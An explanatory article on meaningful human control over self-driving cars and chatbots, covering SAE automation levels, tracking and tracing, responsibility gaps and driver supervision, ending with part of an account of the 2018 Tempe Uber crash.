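# Meaningful human control over self-driving vehicles and chatbots

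## What does it mean for a person to control a system that acts on its own?

People control an automated system when they direct, approve, correct or stop its actions, even though it can act without step-by-step instructions. This control is now an everyday matter because some vehicles steer, brake and accelerate by themselves, and chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, answer questions on behalf of companies, advise strangers and carry out tasks such as sending email. Both kinds of system make most decisions without human input but leave some to people.

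A driver on a motorway switches on a feature that keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver can override it at any moment with the brake or the wheel, but until then the car makes many small corrections without anyone approving them. The manufacturer's engineers also have some control, because they fixed in advance what the feature can do and at what speeds.

Suppose a customer asks a retailer's chatbot for a refund on a broken kettle. The customer can start the process but cannot approve the refund or overrule a refusal. If the retailer lets the chatbot pay out up to €50 and sends larger claims to an employee, no person approves the refund for a €30 kettle, but an employee must approve one for a €300 coffee machine. The manager who chose the €50 limit sees neither conversation, but settles more refunds through that choice than any employee does.

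Decision authority is the power to decide what a system does, whether by starting an action, approving it, vetoing it, or setting the rules the system follows. With both self-driving vehicles and chatbots, several people share this authority, and the person closest to the system does not always have the most.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and military planners often describe these arrangements by a person's place in a "loop", the repeating cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A human is in the loop when the system cannot carry out a given decision until a person makes or approves it, as with the coffee machine. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as the motorway driver does. A human is out of the loop when the system acts with nobody there to approve or stop it at the time, as with the kettle.

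Authors use these terms differently. In the weapons debate, "in the loop" can mean just that a person picked the target, so a missile that homes in by itself after launch still qualifies. Some driving researchers reserve the phrase for a driver who is continuously steering and using the pedals, which would exclude the motorway driver. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) noted in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* that their field had no consensus on what "out of the loop" means or how to measure it. Defining the terms by decisions rather than by physical control of a vehicle lets them apply to chatbots as well as cars. The same system can then have a human in the loop for one decision and out of it for the next.

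### Levels of driving automation

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers, provides the standard vocabulary for vehicles. It defines six levels of driving automation based on who performs the driving task. That task covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing the destination.

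At Level 0 the driver does all of this, even if the car can brake in an emergency. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but the driver must watch the road, supervise the system constantly and take over immediately when necessary. The motorway car is at Level 2.

At Level 3 the system does all the driving, and the person behind the wheel need not supervise it. That person must still respond to obvious failures, such as a burst tyre, and to a takeover request, which is the car's signal to resume driving. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, so anyone on board is a passenger. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive. According to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a short guide in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, the robotaxis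 of Waymo, a sister company of Google, are at Level 4, and no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026.

Systems up to Level 4 are limited to an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that engineers designed them for. One example from SAE International is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 have to enforce these limits themselves. At Level 2 the driver, who already has to watch constantly, also has to judge whether the feature suits the road.

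When a Level 4 system cannot continue, it tries to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as being parked at the roadside. Depending on the failure, it may leave the traffic lanes or stop in the current one. A Level 3 system may be able to do this where there is a clear hard shoulder, but it cannot do so reliably everywhere, so the person decides whether to stop. If the person never responds, some vehicles stop in their current path of travel as a last resort.

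A Level 4 car may also ask for help from a remote assistant, a distant worker who gives it advice or answers while it continues to drive itself. SAE International describes a car that stops for an object in its lane and a remote assistant who looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The human is in the loop for that decision, although the car drove the previous ten miles without one. In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person steers, brakes and accelerates directly. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026) has published guidance on how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants.

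Manufacturers assign the levels according to the intended design, and no test can establish a system's level from outside. The levels describe the role a person is supposed to play, whatever that person actually does. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, in SAE International's terms, the user who stands ready to take over. Specialists also differ on the roles. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) labels Level 3 "supervised autonomy", although SAE International does not ask the person to supervise at that level.

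### Three kinds of chatbot

Chatbots have no equally settled scale. For questions of control it helps to sort them by what they can affect.

Customer-service chatbots answer on behalf of a business. They can quote its policies, change a booking or, as with the kettle, spend its money. An employee called a support agent is in reserve to take over the conversation. This transfer from chatbot to person is called a handoff.

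Other chatbots talk with the public about almost anything, from homework to illness to loneliness. They produce only text, so any harm usually comes through what the user then believes or does. They send too many replies for employees to read each one beforehand. Instead, the developer's staff write rules for the chatbot to follow, and safety reviewers may examine conversations that software has flagged as worrying.

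The remaining kind acts on a user's accounts or files. It might send messages, buy tickets, delete documents or run code. The user often has the power to approve these actions through a permission prompt, which asks for confirmation before the chatbot carries one out. Some mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, may be impossible to undo, unlike a mistaken sentence in a conversation, which can often be corrected in the next one.

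A single product can do all of this within an hour, so the category depends more on the task than on the brand. A user who asks a chatbot for a recipe and then asks it to clear out an inbox has moved from one category to another, perhaps without noticing.

### Four stages of a decision

The word "automated" is imprecise, because a machine can take over some parts of a decision and leave others to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage of a system to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

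In the motorway car, sensors gather information about lane markings and the gap ahead, and the driver also gathers it by watching the road. Software does part of the analysis, but SAE International assumes that a Level 2 system will fail to recognise some events, so the driver has to complete it. The software chooses each small change of steering and speed, while the driver chooses the route and whether to use the feature. The car steers and brakes by itself unless the driver overrides it. The driver therefore has something to do at every stage, mostly checking.

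In the refund case, by contrast, the chatbot gathers the facts from the order record and the customer's messages, then compares them with the retailer's policy. It also decides on the kettle refund. For the coffee machine, an employee decides, and a payment system then sends the money automatically. The employee has full authority over that decision but little part in the other stages.

One weakness of that position is that the employee's choice depends on what the earlier stages delivered. If the chatbot's summary leaves out the customer's remark that the machine gave off sparks, the employee may approve a correct refund and miss a fire hazard. Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out more generally that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can give them the new work of coordinating with the automated system.

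Weapons can also automate some stages and leave others to a person. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) contrasts a sentry gun with precision-guided munitions. The gun uses motion detectors to find targets automatically, but it does not fire automatically. With the munitions, a person selects the target, and the weapon then moves and triggers by itself. Calling either weapon simply "autonomous" tells a regulator very little about which decisions a person makes.

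### Control, authority, responsibility and liability

SAE International strongly discourages phrases such as "the driver has control" because engineers, lawyers and the public mean different things by "control". The word covers at least four ideas that need to be distinguished.

Practical control is the ability to make a system behave as one intends in time for it to matter. Decision authority is the recognised power to settle what the system does. The sleeping Level 3 user has the authority to take over the car but cannot control it while asleep. The gap between authority and control can be harder to see when the person is awake and approving decisions. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each recommended strike exercises little judgment, if any. A support agent who clears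 a long queue of refunds in the same way is in the loop by definition but adds almost nothing to the decision.

Moral responsibility concerns whom it is fair to blame or praise, which usually depends on what the person knew and could have done. Legal liability concerns who must pay or face punishment, and a company can be liable even if its staff did nothing blameworthy. A system's level of automation does not determine either one. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports criticism that these levels do not identify who is responsible for what a system does, and SAE International describes its own levels as technical rather than legal.

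According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas the driver remains responsible at Level 2. That difference helps to explain why carmakers favour "Level 2+", a marketing term for advanced, often hands-free Level 2 systems. High cost and weak demand also count against Level 3. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with its S-Class and EQS. For now, people who use automation in their own cars will mostly be supervising it and will remain responsible for the driving.

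### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" arose in the political debate on autonomous weapons. Calvert traces it to Article 36, a British campaign group, in 2013. The worry was that a weapon might select and attack people without a human decision, or with only a token one, which the word "meaningful" was meant to rule out.

Not all governments adopted the wording. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive had already asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Firlej and Taeihagh, American officials avoided "control" because it suggested a weapon that depends on constant human input. The officials wanted to count judgment that people exercise earlier, through design, testing and training. Firlej and Taeihagh call this indirect control, and distinguish it from direct control, such as an operator's power to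 override the machine. The distinction also fits the refund case, where the manager's €50 limit is indirect control and the employee's approval is direct control.

The idea then spread to civilian technology, and Calvert finds it most developed in driving and healthcare. Unlike the campaigners who feared that weapons would remove people from decisions about killing, many transport officials hoped that automation would remove the human driver. By 2018 US federal transport officials no longer assumed in their guidance that an automated vehicle needed a human driver, although some states still required a safety driver.

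Scholars have complained from early on that the concept of meaningful human control is too vague to apply. The most influential attempt to make it precise sets two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant people's reasons. The second, tracing, is that the behaviour can be traced back to someone who understands the system and their own responsibility for it, and who can therefore fairly answer for what it does.

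Whether a person can exercise such control depends heavily on how much time they have to act. SAE International gives times only for drivers. For everyone else, it depends on whether the system can safely wait. A chatbot can hold a pending refund, and a car that has parked itself can stay parked, but a chatbot cannot safely wait when a user is in immediate danger. The table sets out the main arrangements on that basis.

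| Person | What the person decides | Place in the loop | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Level 2) | Whether to correct or override the car, and whether the feature suits the road | On the loop | None to spare: must act immediately |
| Driver on call (Level 3) | How to respond to a takeover request or an obvious failure: drive on or stop | Outside the loop until the car asks or fails | At least several seconds after a takeover request |
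| Remote assistant (Level 4) | How to resolve a situation the car cannot manage, such as a blocked lane | In the loop when the car waits for an answer | No set time; longer if the car has stopped somewhere safe |
| Support agent | Whether to grant a request, or how to continue a conversation after a handoff | In the loop for decisions reserved to staff | Usually as long as the customer will wait |
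| Safety reviewer | Whether a flagged conversation calls for action, and what action | On the loop, often after the reply has gone out | Depends on the danger; very little in an emergency |
| Approving user | Whether the chatbot may carry out a proposed action | In the loop for actions that need permission | As long as the user likes, if the action can wait |

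## What makes human control meaningful rather than nominal?

Control is nominal when a person has authority over a system but does not control it in practice, like a support agent who approves refunds by reflex or a user asleep in a Level 3 car. When such a system causes harm, people may blame someone who could not have prevented it or find nobody to blame.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine that learns causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) summarises his argument that it is fair to blame people for a harm only if they could to some degree predict and control what caused it. A machine that learns from data or experience may do things that neither its programmers nor its users expected, which makes it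 hard to blame any of them fairly. Other writers have since put more weight on the complexity and opacity of these systems than on learning itself.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap, and a single accident could involve all of them. Suppose a city's driverless shuttle injures a pedestrian. There is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame for the injury. There is a moral accountability gap if the engineers cannot understand the shuttle's behaviour well enough to explain it to anyone, and a public accountability gap if city officials cannot explain it to the public. There is an active responsibility gap if the people who designed, ran or used the shuttle were unaware of their duty to prevent such injuries, or were unable or unmotivated to fulfil it.

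Fixing one gap can leave the others open. Software that explains the shuttle's decisions would help the engineers account for the crash, but would not by itself let anyone prevent the next one. A law that made the shuttle a legal person would let the pedestrian sue it, but the officials would still be unable to explain the crash.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing, to avoid such gaps. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility and applied it to whole systems of people and machines. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*).

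*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares tracking, or responsiveness to the relevant people's reasons, to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with humidity alone. A car that slows down whenever children are near the kerb tracks a reason that matters to parents and most drivers. If it slows down only where there is a school sign, it does not track that reason, because it is responding to the sign rather than to the children.

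Tracing requires someone involved in the system's design or use who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. This person needs practical skill as well as theoretical knowledge. Good tracking does not make up for the absence of such a person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rule out systems that no person understands and endorses, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be" (quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, 2025).

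Both conditions can be met to different degrees, and different people may meet them. A car can track the reasons of a passenger who knows nothing about cars, as long as someone else understands the car and accepts responsibility for it.

A stop button alone doesn't guarantee that either condition is met. An attendant on the city's shuttle, for example, might have no control except an emergency stop. If she wants the shuttle to slow down near a school, she can only halt it in traffic or let it keep its usual speed. She may not know when to press the button, because nobody has told her which obstacles the sensors tend to miss, and she may assume that the operating company would answer for an accident. Unless the designers or the company have addressed these problems, the shuttle fails both conditions even though someone on board can stop it.

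The pilots of the Boeing 737 Max had far more controls than a stop button, yet two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) lists among the causes faulty sensors in a new automatic control system, poor design and testing, and pilots who did not know the aircraft had the system.

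By contrast, 64 fully automated metros were running in 42 cities in 2018. Barriers keep other traffic and people off the tracks, and staff monitor the trains from control rooms. Calvert and colleagues know of no major accident caused mainly by a failure of the automation, though they note that data on minor incidents are limited. Such a metro can plausibly meet both conditions without a driver. The trains' behaviour reflects what passengers and transport officials want, while engineers and control-room staff understand the system and answer for it. Metro designers have a great advantage over makers of cars for public roads because they can simplify the surroundings.

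### Immediate and distant reasons

Tracking is hard to apply until someone specifies which reasons matter. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering reasons by how closely they bear on what the system is doing. According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, this scale draws on traffic psychology and philosophical work about intention. A driver's intention to steer left now is at the immediate end. The plan to overtake is a little further away, and the wish to reach the office by nine is further still. A regulator's aim of reducing road deaths and the values of society at large are at the distant end. Distant reasons are broader, and the people who hold them are usually further from the vehicle in time and space.

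The ordering can include controllers who never touch the vehicle, and Calvert and colleagues explicitly add designers and policymakers. They also add vehicles and roads, because people build their reasons into both. For example, a traffic authority marks a solid line down the middle of a road where it judges overtaking to be dangerous. Distant controllers can also change a system later, such as when a manufacturer updates its software after an accident.

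*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can follow immediate reasons perfectly while failing distant ones. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to delete every email older than a year, and it deletes receipts she needs for her tax return. The chatbot has done what she asked but defeated one of her larger purposes. Placing the two reasons on the scale from immediate to distant makes the conflict visible, but someone still has to decide which should prevail.

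### A slow cyclist and a double yellow line

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues at Delft presented one such conflict to 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. A passenger is on the way to an important meeting and will arrive on time if the car keeps its speed. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty for now, and there is no safe passing zone in sight. In the real case on which *CARE Drive* (2026) draws, the automated car stayed behind the cyclist for a long time.

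| Person | Reasons | If the car waits | If the car crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or passenger | To arrive safely and on time | Safe but late | On time, with some risk from oncoming traffic |
| Cyclist | To ride in safety and comfort | Has a car close behind, perhaps for minutes | Soon rid of the car, if it leaves enough room |
| Regulator | To keep the road safe through rules that everyone follows | The car obeys the rule | The car breaks the rule briefly |

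Waiting is lawful, but it is not neutral, because it places a burden on the cyclist as well as the passenger.

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) turns these reasons into numbers that a car's software can calculate. Each person has a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the car's behaviour fully satisfies that person's reason.

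The regulator's score is 1 while the car stays on its own side. When the car is x metres over the line, the score is e^(−0.2x), which gives about 0.82 at one metre and 0.67 at two. The driver's score is 1 until the car has followed closely for longer than the driver will tolerate. It then falls as e^(−0.2t), where t is the number of seconds beyond that limit, and reaches about 0.37 after five seconds. The cyclist's score is a number for safety, which depends on the distance to the car, multiplied by a number for comfort, which depends on how long the car has been too close, so a low value for either lowers the whole score. The software plans a new path when any score falls below a minimum that the designers have set.

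These minimums settle the conflict. If the regulator's minimum is 1, the car is never allowed to cross the line, no matter how long it has been behind the cyclist. A minimum of 0.8 lets it cross by about a metre. Whoever picks the number has decision authority over every such encounter, much like the manager who set the €50 refund limit. The simulations suggest that the method can make a car re-evaluate a path that serves someone badly, but they do not establish that real cyclists or regulators would accept the scores.

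Tracking requires the car's behaviour to change when relevant facts change, though it cannot require the car to satisfy everyone here, since that is impossible. The car should stay back if a bend hides oncoming traffic, and three minutes behind the cyclist should count more in favour of passing than ten seconds. A car that always waits tracks the painted line rather than the safety the line is meant to protect.

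The specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed consistently put safety first and were more flexible about obeying the rule. The study's proposed principles therefore allow limited, justified departures from the law where strict obedience would undermine important values. However, 18 specialists do not represent cyclists or legislators, and a manufacturer that programs thousands of cars to break a rule does something more serious than a driver who breaks it once. A regulator who agreed with the specialists could change the rule to permit a slow and careful pass, so that a car could serve the law's purpose without breaking it.

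Tracing also requires somebody to know that the car sometimes crosses double lines, understand when its sensors might miss an oncoming vehicle, and accept responsibility for the policy. The engineer who set the minimum scores might meet these requirements, but a passenger reading papers for the meeting does not.

### A refused refund

The same conditions apply to the retailer's chatbot. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle asks for a €30 refund two days after the return period has ended and mentions that the kettle gave off sparks. The chatbot cites the deadline and refuses. The retailer wants to prevent false claims, but it also wants to keep its customers and hear about dangerous goods. Legislators may have given buyers rights that a shop's deadline cannot remove.

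Tracking is easier to check here than on the road, because staff can repeat the conversation with one fact changed. If the chatbot gives the same answer to a customer whose kettle is dangerous and to one who dislikes its colour, it tracks the date and ignores the danger, which matters to everyone involved. It also fails if it gives a refund to anyone who asks five times, since persistence may wear down an employee but does not justify a refund. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports an argument that the reasons to track are those that justify an action, which may differ from those that happen to move the person giving the instructions.

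Tracing can fail even though many people contributed to the refusal. The company that built the underlying model does not know the retailer's policy. The manager who wrote the policy has never seen how the chatbot interprets it. The support agent who receives the complaint understands what went wrong but cannot change the instructions. The retailer could fix this without having an employee approve each €30 claim. One manager could review a sample of refusals, with the power to change the instructions and a clear duty to answer for the results.

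Liu and Xu would let AI decide by itself in low-risk routine work, which they say includes basic customer support. For ordinary returns, that is compatible with both conditions as long as there is someone like this manager. But the sparks show that "customer support" is too broad a category to judge risk by.

### Designing and scoring control

Tracking and tracing describe a well-controlled system but not how to build one. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore derived four design properties from them and illustrated these with automated cars and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

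The system should have an explicit moral operational design domain, which covers the situations in which it ought to work as well as the conditions in which it can. The retailer's chatbot may be able to reply to a customer who reports an electric shock, but the retailer could decide that the chatbot ought not to handle such a report alone.

People and machines also need compatible representations of the task, each other's abilities and who is in charge. For example, it is dangerous for a driver to believe that the car is steering while the car's software registers the driver as steering.

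People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A manager who has the final say on hiring but approves the software's list without assessing anyone has authority but doesn't use the ability it requires. A driver who is out of practice may no longer be able to control the car.

Finally, there should be explicit links between the machine's actions and the decisions of people who know that they are morally responsible. These links have to be traceable in both directions. The manager who sets the refund deadline should realise at the time that the chatbot will apply it to faulty goods, and an investigator should be able to trace the refused refund for the kettle back to the manager's decision.

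Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider each of these four properties necessary, but they do not claim that together they are sufficient. They also do not specify how much of each is enough, which they expect to depend on the setting.

Simeon Calvert and other Delft researchers took a more numerical approach to tracing in 2019. According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, assessors rate each person involved on a six-point scale, with 5 as the top score, for four aspects in turn:

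- exercise of operational control over the vehicle
- human involvement in that control
- ability to understand and use the system
- understanding of one's own moral responsibility for it

For each aspect, the assessors take the highest score that anyone achieves. They compare it with the result for the previous aspect and carry the lower number forward, so a strong score later cannot make up for a weak one earlier. In the test case, a car that could switch between manual and automated driving scored 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement and 2 for each of the other aspects, so its final score was 2 out of 5. A person or the automated system was nearly always operating the car, so by this measure its weakness was in what people understood.

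The ratings are subjective, and the arithmetic can mislead. Suppose an engineer scores 5 for understanding the system and 1 for accepting responsibility, while a driver scores 1 and 5. The assessors would record 5 for both aspects, although tracing requires one person to have both. Taking each person's lowest score, and then the highest of those, would give 1.

### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave it to society to decide which people and reasons are relevant. They see this as a process of moral and political decision-making that nobody should standardise once and for all.

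A critic can fairly object that this allows almost anything. A retailer could instruct its chatbot to refuse valid claims because few customers complain twice, and the chatbot would track the retailer's reasons very well. One reply is to count only reasons that justify an action, as Suryana and colleagues did in their cyclist interviews. This excludes the retailer's wish to wear its customers down. The Delft synthesis of 2022 had used a wider definition that included all of a person's intentions, goals and plans. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues instead accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong, because control equips people to act responsibly but cannot make them do so.

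The narrower definition serves the customer better, but it shifts the disagreement to which reasons justify an action. Punctuality and safety are both respectable reasons in the cyclist case, and defining "reason" does not establish which matters more. The theory is still useful because designers who apply it have to state whose reasons the system serves, and other people can then object.

### Responsibility on paper

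A company might try to satisfy tracing by naming an employee as the chatbot's responsible supervisor, sending her on a course about how it works and having her sign a form, without giving her any power to change or stop it. She would understand the system and her own responsibility for it, which seems to be all that the definition requires.

Defenders of the theory reply that tracing depends on what the person can actually do. Calvert and colleagues warn against nominal responsibility, which an organisation assigns but nobody could reasonably fulfil. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests checking whether the person had the authority to halt the action, access to the relevant information, tools to change the outcome, and time to intervene. If not, the organisation can move the responsibility to whoever already has those controls. It also suggests interviewing the people involved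 on questions such as when they think an action needs human approval. Inconsistent answers are evidence that they do not share an understanding of who is responsible.

This reply works, but it makes tracing more demanding than its short definition suggests, since a job title and a signature are not enough to establish it.

Someone who fails the check may still take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, called this position the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision, and in Elish's metaphor the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they barely controlled. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) associates the problem especially with rules that require a human in the loop but produce only rubber-stamping.

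A driver is in such a position when the manufacturer and the law expect them to intervene faster than people can. Takeover times range from 2 to 26 seconds in research that Calvert and colleagues cite. A support agent may be in the same position when she apologises for a chatbot's refusal that she could not have prevented, and then receives the customer's one-star rating. Disciplining her does not change the chatbot, which will refuse the next customer in the same way. These responsibility gaps may be hard to notice because somebody does take the blame.

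### Is there a gap at all?

Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, have argued that AI does not create responsibility gaps, or at least not new or important ones. Their position has some force, since companies answered for products with unexpected faults long before machine learning existed. If the city's shuttle injures a pedestrian, the city and the manufacturer can both apologise, pay compensation and change the design, because one chose to run the shuttle and the other chose to sell it. If nobody could have foreseen the injury, it may have been just an accident, in which case the lack of a culprit is not a problem that needs fixing.

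The division into four kinds of gap is the main defence against this argument. A city that compensates the injured person and apologises may still be unable to explain what happened, and nobody may be in a position to prevent the next injury. Santoni de Sio and colleagues also accept that some causes are old, such as the number of people who contribute to a single outcome in any large organisation, so their case does not depend on the problem being new. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* shifts the emphasis further by calling the problem a "control-gap". On that view, building systems whose risks are morally acceptable matters more than finding someone to blame.

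This answer is convincing for designers. Even a sceptic who thinks the retailer is always responsible for its chatbot should want someone at the company to notice a pattern of bad refusals and stop it. Whether blame is ever truly missing is still disputed, but that question matters more to victims and courts than to engineers.

### Measuring tracking and tracing

Recent work at Delft has focused on measuring the two conditions. Suryana's doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), combines the cyclist studies with research on users of partly automated cars and with simulator experiments. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulator study, examines how drivers' sense of control and responsibility related to what they did when the automation failed to detect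 a motorcyclist.

Suryana concludes that records of behaviour can capture some aspects of tracking but are not enough to infer tracing. A driver who brakes in time may have understood the car's limits or may have been lucky, so investigators also have to find out what the driver knew and felt responsible for. Similarly, chatbot logs can show that an employee approved a refund after four seconds, but not whether the employee understood what the chatbot had left out.

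*CARE Drive* applies tracking to vision language models, which process images and text together and are closely related to the models behind chatbots. It uses the cyclist scenario to evaluate whether such a model's driving decisions respond to human reasons. Such a test covers only tracking, because a model's answers cannot show that any person understands the model or will take responsibility for it.

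None of these methods can certify a system as fully controlled. One of the propositions for debate accompanying Suryana's dissertation is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". Another is that operators will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, a car that drives smoothly enough to reassure its driver also weakens the sense of responsibility that the driver's supervision depends on.

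## Can a driver safely supervise a car that does most of the driving?

The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to notice when it is about to make a mistake and correct it in time. Drivers can often do this when they are paying attention and know what the car tends to get wrong. But the evidence suggests that people do not reliably stay attentive while supervising a machine that seldom fails, and that the car's design affects how quickly they lose attention.

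### Why watching is harder than driving

Steering holds a driver's attention because lapses have immediate effects. Someone who daydreams for two seconds on a bend feels the car drift and looks up. If the car steers itself, the same lapse has no effect, so nothing prompts the driver to concentrate again. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare event, then declines. Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, describes research in which people who monitored a highly automated vehicle for even fairly short periods responded more slowly and were more likely to collide.

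Complacency, by contrast, comes from the car's reliability. A driver whose car has handled the same junction correctly forty times has good reason to expect it to do so again, and checks less carefully. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, has found complacency among ships' crews as well as drivers. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

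A more reliable Level 2 car can therefore be harder to supervise, at least until it is reliable enough to need no supervision. Drivers stay alert in a car that brakes for shadows every few miles, but they get almost no practice catching a dangerous mistake that happens once a year. Automation bias causes a similar problem for people who review a machine's recommendations, though they usually have more time to think.

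Even an attentive driver can be wrong about which features are on. In some cars, a tug on the wheel switches off the automatic steering but leaves the cruise control running. The car still holds its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, so the driver may not notice the change and may expect the car to steer around the next bend. Researchers call this mode confusion. It becomes more likely when a car has several features with different abilities, or when the automation switches itself on and off without a clear signal.

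The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to and leave the rest to a person. That person has to deal with the hardest moments but gets less practice, because the machine does the routine work. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) connects her argument with evidence that drivers who have used reliable Level 2 systems for a long time begin to look around like passengers and, in extreme cases, fall asleep.

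### Seconds and metres

At 130 km/h, a common motorway speed limit in Europe, a car that gives its driver ten seconds to take over travels about 360 metres in that time. This is acceptable only if the automation can drive safely for the whole distance, as a Level 3 system is designed to do. With a Level 2 system, the driver has no guaranteed time to take over.

Measured takeover times vary widely. Bo Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found an average of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 130 km/h covers nearly 100 metres in that time. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster when the situation was urgent. Calvert and colleagues cite times of up to 26 seconds, in which the same car would travel more than 900 metres.

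These figures mostly record when the driver brakes or turns the wheel, which is easier to measure than when the driver understands the scene. Someone who looks up from a phone can grab the wheel within a second without knowing whether a lorry is in the next lane, and a swerve into that lane would still count as a fast takeover. If designers set the warning period to the average reaction time, about half of drivers would have too little time even to act, and others would act before they knew what to do.

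### When the car gives no warning

Takeover experiments usually measure a driver's response time from a warning, such as a chime or a vibrating seat. A silent failure comes with no warning, because the system has not detected that anything is wrong. It may miss a motorcyclist or mistake a parked lorry for a bridge, and drive on while appearing to the driver to work normally. The driver has to notice the hazard, realise that the car is not going to respond, and then act.

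Only supervision involves the middle step. Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second. Its stopping distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. With gentle braking of 3 m/s², it has to start slowing 32 metres before the line. With hard braking of 8 m/s², it can start as late as 12 metres before the line. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake by itself therefore has 20 metres, or about 1.4 seconds, to conclude that it won't and press the pedal.

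A supervising driver may respond later than an unassisted one, even when both are watching the road equally closely, because the supervising driver has to wait to see whether the car will brake. The driver could avoid this delay by always braking early, but would then hardly be using the system.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its own automated driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crossing. A trained Uber employee, called an operator, sat in the driver's seat, and their job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

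| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar, but classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
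| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down, then looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

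The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system had detected her early enough but could not predict where she was going. Uber's engineers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and they had designed the software to discard an object's previous movements whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time the software reclassified her from "vehicle" to "other" or "bicycle", it treated her as a new object with no history, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

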